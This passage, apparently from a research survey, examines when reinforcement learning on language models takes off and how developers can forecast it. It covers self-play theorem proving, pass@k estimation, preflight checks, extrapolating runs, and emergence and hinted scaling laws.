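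The Guide was essential, even though Lean rejected every false proof. Without it, the Conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted theorems that were suitably difficult but did not help with the targets. Eventually, more than 80% of them had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". With the Guide, training continued for 200 rounds, and within 80 rounds the system had solved more theorems than the estimated long-run limit of ordinary RL. The researchers estimated that the method's limit was 7% higher than that of RL.

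The 7-billion-parameter model solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover, but it made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, while the larger model made four attempts at each. The result therefore shows what a long search can achieve and doesn't compare the models' general ability.

The Solver can also make the loop fail. If its attempts at a theorem become too similar, they tend to all succeed or all fail, and the Conjecturer then gets no reward for finding the right difficulty. Bailey and colleagues saw this with a standard group-based RL method and chose a simpler one that trains only on correct proofs of theorems the Solver proves at most half the time.

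### A strong model or a reliable checker

This evidence is mixed on whether self-play needs a strong base model. Larger models gained more in *Absolute Zero* and kept improving for longer in *R-Zero* and *Tool-R0*. But a model that played tic-tac-toe worse than chance improved through *SPIRAL*, and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote useful exercises in *SOAR*. These two results are hard to reconcile with a general minimum size or benchmark score.

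The alternative is that any model can improve if it has a reliable checker and tasks that get harder gradually. Games fit this description best, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-play also works remarkably well for language models when a program can verify the answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the approach to questions that require web searches, using the search environment instead of human-written questions and answers. The results of Pu and colleagues also favour this explanation, because whether training collapsed depended on the task filter.

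However, a reliable checker was not enough in the Lean experiments. Lean never accepted a false proof, but the Conjecturer still produced useless theorems when it had no Guide. The range of problems has to lead towards something worth learning, and outside games the base model usually has to create it. The model needs to write valid problems, solve some of them and, in the Lean experiments, recognise which ones are relevant.

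The required skill can be modest. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B initially wrote its theorems in the required format only 51.5% of the time, which was enough because RL then improved it. It followed the format for the Guide's scores 54.7% of the time. Since the Guide would receive no RL, the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples, which raised the figure above 99%. A developer may be able to supply a missing skill with a little fine-tuning, as long as the model already understands the subject well enough to write problems about it.

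The checker is harder to replace. Zhao and colleagues could use a single model for both roles because Python checked the answers. When Huang and colleagues tried a single model in *R-Zero*, it also had to supply the answers. Performance peaked after one round, and the share of correct labels fell from 63% to 33% by the third. A larger model may delay this decline, but none of the sizes tested in *R-Zero* prevented it.

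## Predicting whether a training run will take off

Researchers found most of the thresholds described so far only by training models and seeing which runs succeeded. A developer deciding whether to pay for a run would like to predict its success from the base model, the task and the training recipe. Measurements of the base model help, but researchers have tested them mainly on models that could already learn the task, so the evidence is better for predicting how much a model will improve than whether it will improve at all.

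### Sampling whole solutions

The most direct signal is pass@k on the problems that RL will use. When *k* equals the group size, pass@k is the probability that a group contains at least one success. Multiplying its average by the number of groups gives the expected number of successful groups, which was the best predictor of take-off in the key-and-hammer puzzles. For example, a pass@16 of 1% implies about 96 successful groups in a run of 9,600 groups of 16. Cai and colleagues similarly link pass@k to useful groups, but as an interpretation, not a guarantee, because real samples may not be independent.

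The usual way to estimate pass@k is to draw $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is the chance that a random selection of $k$ of these attempts includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 256, the estimate for pass@64 is 44%. Putting the measured success rate of 2/256 into the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 39%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@$k$ on average. If no attempt is correct, the estimate is zero for every $k$, however few attempts the developer has made.

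### Estimating successes too rare to sample

Another signal is the likelihood of a known correct solution. The developer feeds the solution to the model and multiplies the probabilities the model gives each token. This works even if the model would almost never produce the solution itself, but it covers only one wording. A solution of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, although the model may often solve the problem with other wordings. The likelihood is therefore a lower bound on the success rate, and is more useful for ranking problems than for estimating how often the model will solve them.

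Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a winning switch to the hammer at every decision because their puzzles offer only a few actions at each point. They weighted each probability by the chance that the model had not switched earlier, and sampled only the rest of the game. The resulting estimate is right on average even when the model picks the hammer once in 100,000 decisions. The method requires knowing which choice leads to success, which is rarely possible for a proof or a large program.

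Qu proposes giving the model the first $t$ steps of a verified solution and measuring how often it finishes correctly. The *handoff curve* $H(t)$ is the probability that it does, so $H(0)$ is its unaided success rate. If $H(t)$ is much higher than $H(0)$, this suggests that the model can carry out the later steps but has trouble putting a whole solution together.

The curve might also help estimate an unaided success rate that is too low to measure by sampling. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. It then finishes 17% of attempts when given the first 15 steps, and 2.8% when given the first 10. Success falls about sixfold for every five steps removed, and extrapolating gives 0.08% with no help. But this estimate would be far too high if the first step needed an idea that the model almost never produces. Qu's experiments did not test whether the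 handoff curve predicts the results of RL.

To test component skills, the developer gives the model the correct intermediate state for each step, names the operation to perform, and measures how often the model gets it right. Qu uses the lowest of these rates, because one unreliable step can block the whole solution. In the string puzzles, these scores could wrongly predict either success or failure, so the tests are more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting whether training will take off. A model that lacks a component skill needs practice on it, and one that has them all needs examples of combining them.

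### What a zero is worth

If a model fails a problem in all 128 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate $p$ is 2.3%, because the probability of 128 failures, $(1-p)^{128}$, is 5% at that rate. For $n$ failures, the bound is roughly $3/n$. With a success rate of 2.3%, 31% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and RL would have plenty to learn from.

How much can be concluded from a test with no successes depends on the size of the planned run. A run with 9,600 groups of 16 attempts can expect 35 successful groups, the number that gave even odds in the puzzles, if the success rate is about 1 in 4,400. Ruling out that rate takes about 13,000 attempts without a success, or 9% of the attempts in the run. More generally, if successes are rare, ruling out a rate that would give $D$ successful groups on average takes about $3/D$ times as many attempts as the run, so ruling out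 a rate that would give even one takes about three times as many.

The attempts also need to cover many problems, because successes may be concentrated on a few. If a model fails every attempt at 150 test problems, as many as 2% of similar problems could still be within its reach. In a training set of 2,000, that would be 40 problems. (Gemma, the exception in Qu's experiments, had only six.)

A score of zero can also come from a faulty test. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a run on the Countdown number puzzle in which a 256-token limit cut off every attempt. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts ran over, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3. In another test, a model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning before giving an answer, and the checking program took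 an intermediate number as the answer. Reading a few attempts before interpreting a zero would catch both errors.

### A preflight check

After the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps, Verma adopted a rule of sampling some groups with the training settings before a run, checking that some contain both successes and failures, and deciding in advance when to give up. Verma also recommends recording separately how many groups are all wrong and how many are all right. Neither kind provides a signal, but all-wrong groups call for easier problems and all-right groups for harder ones.

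The check has to sample enough groups to justify stopping. Sampling 200 groups takes about 2% of the attempts in a run of 9,600 groups. If ten of the 200 contain a success, the full run should have about 480 such groups, even if the model doesn't improve. If none do, the full run could still have as many as 140, which would have been more than enough in the puzzles. Lowering that maximum to 35 requires sampling about 820 groups without a success.

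In the simplest form of GRPO, this larger check need not take extra compute. Groups in which every attempt fails leave the model unchanged, so until the first success, every attempt comes from the base model. A developer can launch the run and stop it if the first 820 groups contain no success.

Stopping a run because it generally seems to be failing is riskier. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics because 70% of the steps showed zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

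A run can pass the check because its groups are mixed for reasons unrelated to the wanted skill, as in the puzzle groups where some keys worked and others jammed. The check should therefore count only successes that use the skill.

### Which measurements predict the final score

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions, then start RL from the version that scores highest. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on hundreds of models in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. In one set of Llama models, the score before RL explained only 43% of the variation in the score after it. Going over the same examples eight times instead of twice raised the score before RL but lowered the final one. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised the score quickly, but RL then improved it less.

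Pass@64 worked better, as did the prediction error on worked solutions held back from fine-tuning, which rises when a model starts to memorise its examples. The table shows how much of the variation in final scores each measurement explained. Kang and colleagues calculated each figure by fitting a straight line to half of the models and using it to predict the scores of the other half.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out error | Pass@64 |
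|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and repetitions | Llama 3 8B | 57% | 88% | 87% |
| Number of examples and repetitions | Mistral NeMo 12B | 29% | 79% | 57% |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 58% | not comparable | 92% |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 73% | not comparable | 98% |

Predicting a score this way requires some completed RL runs to fit the line. Pass@64 can rank candidates without those runs, and it ranked them well in all four comparisons. The comparisons excluded Qwen3 models because RL brought them all to nearly the same score, however they had been fine-tuned. The study covers only mathematics and models that RL could already improve, so it helps in choosing between workable starting points but doesn't show how to recognise an unworkable one.

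Bansal and colleagues came closer to that question by applying RL to unfinished models. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, and the researchers suggest using pass@k as a low-compute test of whether RL will help. But for the early checkpoints where some random seeds failed, they reported only the seeds that improved. The relationship therefore reflects how well successful runs did and leaves out the failures, which a developer would most want to predict.

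Forecasts can be very accurate when training only has to change how often a model does something it already does. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) studied RL from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. The researchers changed how much the reward model valued features such as headers and summaries. Before any training, they drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and measured how strongly each feature varied with the reward. These measurements predicted the direction of all 20 changes in the main test and explained 82% of the change in the main features. The researchers excluded two of the eight reward changes, under a rule set in advance, because they made responses grow out of control.

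A simple model of RL explains both the success and its limits. If training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ grows during training, the average of any feature $f$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{d\eta}=\operatorname{Cov}(f,r)$$

The covariance is easy to measure for headers because they appear in many responses. If a skill appears in none of the sampled responses, its measured covariance is zero, so the method predicts no change even if RL would eventually teach the skill.

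### What earlier runs reveal

Other people's training runs on the same base model can be more informative than measurements of the model itself. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined which competition mathematics problems, among those the base model rarely solved, training would improve performance on most. It compared 18 trained versions of two small models, most of which other groups had released.

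A weak prediction can mean a poor signal or an unpredictable result, so Duan first measured how well separate sets of runs agreed. This gives a *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation an ideal predictor could be expected to reach. It was about 0.9, so most of the average improvement was predictable in principle. The table shows how closely several signals matched that improvement.

| Signal measured before training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
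|---|---|---|
| Base model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Total log-probability of a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Success rate of a larger, related model | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on the same problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best signal or combination of signals explained only 30% of the predictable variation for the first model and 24% for the second. The signals explained about twice as much of the variation in final accuracy, which is easier to predict because a problem that starts with a higher success rate tends to end with one.

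Duan then held out each run in turn and tried to predict its gains, a harder task than predicting the average. The gains of one checkpoint from a different project correlated with those of the held-out run at 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second. The best signal from the base model reached 0.36 and 0.17. Part of the checkpoint's advantage came from subtracting the same estimate of the base model's success rate from both runs, which correlates their errors. With separate estimates, the checkpoint still predicted gains better, at 0.37 versus 0.28 for the first base model and 0.28 versus 0.16 for the second.

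The checkpoint has to come from the same base model, since gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25. Descriptions of the problems, such as their topic and number of steps, explained just 2% of the predictable variation. RL's gains therefore depend heavily on how a particular model handles a problem.

This approach cannot help the first developer to train a model, who has no earlier checkpoint to consult. The study also excluded every problem that the base model never solved in sampling, and people tend to release checkpoints that worked. The approach predicts where a successful run will bring improvement, not whether a run will succeed.

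Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, also used earlier runs, but to predict the effect of a new reward. In theory, if the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the model it would produce is a combination of the models trained on the old rewards:

$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}=\log\pi_{\text{base}}+\sum_k \alpha_k\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{base}}}+\text{constant}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the model trained on reward $k$, $\alpha_k$ is that reward's weight, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In experiments mainly on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the combination recovered most of the gain from RL for such rewards. The method also calculates how much of the new reward's variation the earlier models explain, so a developer knows when to distrust the prediction. But if every sampled response fails, the new reward has no variation to explain and the method can't be used.

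### Extrapolating from the start of a run

A developer could instead pay for the beginning of a run and extrapolate the rest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed a recipe called ScaleRL for which this works well. They fitted the average success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

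$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ the eventual ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed to achieve half of the gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000. Fitted curves also showed that some recipes that look better with little compute end up worse with a lot.

These forecasts apply once learning is under way. Khatri and colleagues usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the fits were more stable without them. The formula suggests one reason. When $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, it reduces to

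$$R(C)\approx R_0+(A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

At this stage, the ceiling and the midpoint affect the curve only in combination, so the data can't distinguish a low ceiling that the run will soon reach from a high one that is much further away. If success has not begun to rise, the steepness is also unknown.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve to two training runs up to step 200, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curve's predictions held up well on mathematics but less well on coding and planning. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the early data about as well. After step 200, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the run that also included coding levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. The researchers derived both shapes mathematically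 for a phase in which the model can already carry out its strategies and is learning which to choose. The derivation deliberately starts after an initial period, so it does not cover take-off.

The two-action model from the theory of rare successes shows why extrapolating earlier is difficult. While $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls at a steady rate, so two accurate measurements would be enough to predict take-off. But if $p$ starts at 0.001, it rises to only 0.00125 in the first fifth of the wait. Detecting that rise with reasonable confidence takes about 144,000 attempts at each measurement, almost as many as the 153,600 in the example run.

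In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could forecast training runs by using information beyond the training curve. They collected 682 real runs and gave each forecaster the first 20% of a run, its settings, and a description with some of the code. A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no improvement on repeating the last value. On the smooth error curves of pre-training and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On RL runs, where the curves mostly tracked reward, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13. Removing the description and code lowered that model's RL score to 0.33.

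The RL scores cover only the 133 of 150 runs whose values changed after the first fifth of the run. The other 17 stayed exactly flat, so repeating the last value forecasts them perfectly and leaves no error to improve on. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether a forecaster can distinguish a run that will stay flat from one about to take off.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether forecasters could distinguish 100 runs that later failed from 200 similar healthy ones. Shortly before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Earlier warnings were less accurate. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught only 41% of failures. In at least 38 of the 100 failures, the model had drifted too far from its starting point, so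 the test largely covers runs that break down and provides little evidence about runs that never take off.

Better forecasts do not always lead to better choices. In groups of related pre-training runs, using a language model's forecasts to choose which run to continue saved at least a third of the training budget compared with continuing whichever runs were ahead. In the RL groups, choosing by forecast was no better than that baseline.

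### Odds and single runs

Even when the exact odds are known, the outcome of a single run can be impossible to predict. A forecaster who knows only that the odds are even will be wrong on about half of the runs. Chance has a large effect near the threshold because early successes make later ones more likely, but it matters much less once a run is well under way. When Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times, the estimated ceilings varied by only about two percentage points in either direction.

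Odds are more useful for predicting the results of many training runs than the result of one. A run with a 10% chance of success will probably fail. But if 20 developers each have an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 88%.

Forecasts of failure can also be wrong because the model's success rate can rise before take-off. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed their models each problem 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times, keeping the number of groups the same, 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 out of 10 runs took off, respectively. Their formula predicted about 6 each time. After 100 steps in the runs with eight repeats, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems the model had practised and about 2.5-fold on others. Ordinary RL runs often go through their problems several times, so a forecast based only on the untrained model may be too pessimistic.

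Estimating how often a new recipe will take off requires many runs. Even if 10 out of 20 take off, the true probability could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Researchers can do that many runs with a model of 10 million parameters, but a company planning one very large run has to calibrate its forecast on smaller models or easier tasks and assume that the same relationship holds for the large run.

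## Predicting which future model will cross a threshold

A model below a trainability threshold today may have a successor above it. Predicting when this will happen requires estimating how competent later models will be and how much competence the training method will require by then. Most research concerns the first estimate, and it grew out of a dispute over whether anyone can predict new abilities at all.

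### Sudden abilities and the scores that produce them

Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a Google model of the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so increasing the scale was enough.

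Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced the sudden jumps in models' scores to how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability $p^5$, while the average number of wrong digits is $5(1-p)$. As $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong digits falls from 3.5 to 2.5 to 0.5, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.2% to 3% to 59%. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, were measured with exact-match or multiple-choice scoring, which gives full marks or none. Testing on more problems showed that even the smallest GPT-3 model did arithmetic better than chance.

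The scoring method does not explain every sudden jump in performance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers, and still found sudden improvement on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

A smooth score helps forecasters, but it doesn't help a model learn when the training reward is all or nothing. In the five-digit example, raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the average number of wrong digits by only one, but it raises the share of groups of 16 attempts that contain a correct answer from 4% to 40%. A developer who counted wrong digits could see this rise coming, but the count would not let RL start any earlier. Using the count as the reward might allow an earlier start, but that is a different training method with its own threshold.

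### Small errors on long tasks

Even a good forecast of a smooth quantity can give a poor forecast of success. Suppose a forecaster expects a future model to get each step of a 20-step task right with probability between 0.75 and 0.85. If the steps are independent, its success rate on the whole task is between 0.3% and 3.9%, a twelvefold range. For a 100-step task with the same range of probabilities per step, the highest and lowest success rates would differ by a factor of about 270,000.

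Whether a twelvefold range matters depends on the size of the planned run. With 9,600 groups of 16 attempts, about 475 groups would contain a success at the low end of the range and 4,500 at the high end. Either number would have been plenty in the key-and-hammer puzzles, where 35 such groups gave even odds. With only 350 groups, the numbers would be 17 and 164, so the low end would fall below 35 and the high end above it. Long tasks take a lot of compute to attempt, so runs on them are likely to be short, and the forecast is also worst for these tasks.

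The uncertainty looks more manageable when expressed as a date. If the error rate per step halves every year, it falls from 25% to 15% in about nine months, however many steps the task has. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict roughly when a success rate will pass some level, but not what it will be on a given day.

### A law fitted to weaker models

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that did not yet have it. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which can give a weak model an ability that prompting brings out only in a stronger one.

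They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model, from the pre-training of its 3-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on random subsets of a task's training data, some with only a few hundred examples. As the measure of a checkpoint's general competence they used its pre-training loss $\ell$, its average error in predicting text. For a given amount of fine-tuning data, accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell to some value $E$ and then began to rise:

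$$\text{accuracy}=A\max(E-\ell,\,0)+B$$

$B$ is the flat level and $A$ is the slope after the bend. With more data, the bend came at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker checkpoint. The researchers described this shift with an *emergence law*, where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants:

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

They fitted both equations together, then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should start to do the task without fine-tuning. They had kept the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions out of the fit, and used them to find the actual loss at which this happened.

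Snell and colleagues then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method still worked. It predicted the point of emergence from models with 4.3 times less training compute on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 3.9 times less on the GSM8K word problems. The factor was 2.3 on CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year would get about a year's notice on the first two tasks and about half that on the others.

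They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss, of the true point. Their one forecast nearer the frontier was for LLaMA 2, Meta's open model family, on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. Using the law, they predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on. Only 0.15 nats separated the 70-billion and 325-billion models, so a margin of 0.1 nats is fairly generous for large models.

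The same example shows that emergence and trainability can come at different times. If the 70-billion-parameter model solved a random 0.16% of its attempts, a run of 9,600 groups of 16 would contain about 240 groups with a success. RL might then work on a model that is, by the law's prediction, well before emergence, though it might not if the successes were concentrated on a few easy problems. An ability that looks absent on a benchmark may already occur often enough to train, so the forecast date for it to become visible could be years after it becomes trainable.

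The emergence law is more useful here without its last step. $E(D)$ is how good a model must be before fine-tuning on $D$ examples has any effect, so it is a trainability threshold for fine-tuning. The law describes how this threshold moves as the number of examples grows. It gives no such curve for RL, and Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning shifts the bend.

### Counting successes in a hundred thousand attempts

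Another way to measure a weak model's success rate is to sample answers until it succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, called this PassUntil. They drew answers to each problem until one or two were correct, up to about 100,000 attempts, and divided the number of successes by the number of attempts. If sampling stops at the first success, this estimate is too high on average. For a true rate of 0.001, it averages about 0.007. Stopping at the second success allows an unbiased estimate of 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts.

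Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and used all but the largest to predict the largest. They assumed that the success rate on a problem depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

$$P(N)=e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that they fitted to each problem separately. For the first series, they predicted that the largest model would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems, and it solved 5.990%. Such a close match must be partly luck. The error was about 3% of the true value in the second series, and 19% on a task of guessing films from emojis. The step was also short, from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, or about 2.6 times the compute.

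Some abilities improved faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues studied eight tasks in which the prompt's examples follow an unusual pattern, such as an odd way of writing dates. On five of them, improvement sped up as the models grew, which the researchers call *accelerated emergence*. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve was unclear. A chain of steps cannot explain the acceleration, because the researchers proved that if success at each step follows the formula, success on the whole chain improves more slowly than the formula predicts.

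Another possible explanation is that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and the best one determines its performance. A mechanism that is useless in small models but improves quickly with size would eventually become the best. A curve with two mechanisms fit the data better, but it was fitted after the results were known. If this explanation is right, even precise measurements of small models can mislead, because nearly all of those models' rare successes come from a mechanism that will not matter in larger ones.

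Rare successes are also unevenly spread across prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this unevenness to predict how often a finished model will misbehave when many people use it. The method estimates the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test prompt, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to the highest value expected in a much larger set. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse tests. The method applies to one fixed model, so it cannot predict what a later model will do. But RL often starts from the few problems a model solves most often, and a developer who has tested 1,000 problems might use the same extrapolation to estimate how often the model would solve the easiest of 100,000.

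### Hints for models that score near zero

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the longest successful forecast so far in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave weak models varying amounts of help, so that models with almost no success on a benchmark would score well above zero on easier versions of it. One kind of hint shows the beginning of a worked solution, much like Qu's handoff curve. Another shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden. The third combines the weak model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that has the solution in its prompt.

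More help had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit a single formula to all their measurements, with $C$ as the logarithm of training compute and $H$ as the amount of help:

$$\text{accuracy}=a_0+(a_1-a_0)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the lowest and highest levels of the curve, and the $\beta$s are fitted constants. The full version adds a floor under the curve for models that have not begun to improve. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for a model without help.

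They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained the same way at different sizes. Using the third kind of hint and models trained with at most $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with $10^{23}$. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the small models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Forecasts using the two simpler kinds of hint, which need no stronger model, were also more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons across several model families and benchmarks.

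The thousandfold extrapolation is far larger than the fourfold one by Snell and colleagues, but it is based on one series of models and one benchmark, and only one model was available at the largest size. The method also needs a correct solution to every problem, because it takes its hints from the solutions. A developer can therefore use it to forecast when a model will solve competition mathematics problems, but not when it will solve a research problem that nobody has solved.

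Scores low enough to make hints necessary can still be high enough for RL. Delphi models trained with fewer than $10^{22}$ operations solved 0.5–2% of the GSM8K problems unaided, and Bansal and colleagues got RL to work from about 2% on the same benchmark. But Snell and colleagues note that always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6%. Some of the low scores may therefore come from guessing, which would earn rewards in RL but provide little skill to reinforce.

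### From pre-training loss to results after RL

All these forecasts concern what a model can do before RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, predicted results after it. They pre-trained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. Across 36 combinations of model size and pre-training, they found that

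$$R=f(\ell)+g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R$ is the success rate after RL, $\ell$ is the pre-training loss, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on RL and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The function $f$ gives the success rate at the reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The gain depended mostly on the number of pre-training tokens $T$ and less on the number of parameters $N$.

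Models with a lower pre-training loss almost always did better after RL. With the most RL compute, the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.99, and the loss predicted these results better than it predicted success just before RL. Since developers can already forecast pre-training loss well, the formula lets them estimate the result of a training recipe before anyone runs it. The same pattern appeared in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

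However, the formula is a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, so it cannot describe a run that stays flat until its first successes. The researchers fitted it to puzzles of intermediate difficulty, on which their models made progress. Starting RL from weakly pre-trained models brought only limited gains, and the best way to divide a small compute budget was to use most of it for pre-training. In chess, at least, developers who allocate their compute well would not start RL as soon as it becomes possible. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes RL as lacking its own principles for predicting results at larger scales.

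### Forecasts from other people's models

Most of these methods require a series of models trained in the same way, which a government or an outside researcher may not have. *Observational scaling laws*, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, use the many models that different developers have already trained. According to Snell and colleagues, these laws improve predictions by using correlations between model families. However, the models also differ in their data, architecture and later training, so a trend across them reflects several causes at once.

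*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses such a mixture to estimate a boundary near the best performance that models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. This boundary is more useful than the average for predicting thresholds, because one developer with a good training recipe is enough to show that an ability is trainable. The boundary and the average can be far apart, since models with similar pre-training compute vary widely after later training.

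### The same model with a different seed

Two models with the same size, data and training recipe can still differ in what they learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of Pythia, an open model, at each of five sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seed. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller versions never succeeded, but all ten succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but when they learned it varied between seeds.

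Each model improved abruptly when it learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying these attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the improvement, so the patterns were what the earlier model lacked. The average over many seeds can therefore rise smoothly with size even though each model either has the ability or does not.

For a developer who trains one very large model, the useful forecast is the probability that this model will have the ability. Measuring several small models at each size makes that forecast much more accurate. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one seed per size instead of all those available, the average error of their Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 percentage points.

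Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when an ability would emerge in individual training runs. In 30 small language models with identical settings, a component that attends to the previous token formed before the model learned to continue repeated patterns. The times of the two events had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. But in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the component also appeared in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the later ability, giving false alarms. Adding a second sign removed them. This approach requires knowing the mechanism behind an ability in advance, which is rarely possible for abilities that no model yet has.

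### The requirement moves too

Predicting when a training method will work on a future model requires forecasting both how good the model will be and what the method will require, because methods also change. Suppose that RL on some task currently needs a success rate of one in 1,000, that today's model succeeds once in a million attempts, and that each year's models succeed ten times as often. Models will then reach the required rate in three years, or in a year and a half if better recipes also reduce that rate tenfold each year. METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks that models can complete, so they are evidence about competence but not about what a training method requires.

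Changes to the reward, the training text or the available tools can lower the threshold. A change of reward made the Manufactoria puzzles trainable. On competition mathematics, 10 billion tokens of suitable text increased the gains from RL more than quadrupling the model's size did. Tools reduce the number of steps that a model has to get right by itself. If a program reliably handles 5 of 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 75% of the time succeeds at the whole task 1.3% of the time instead of 0.3%.

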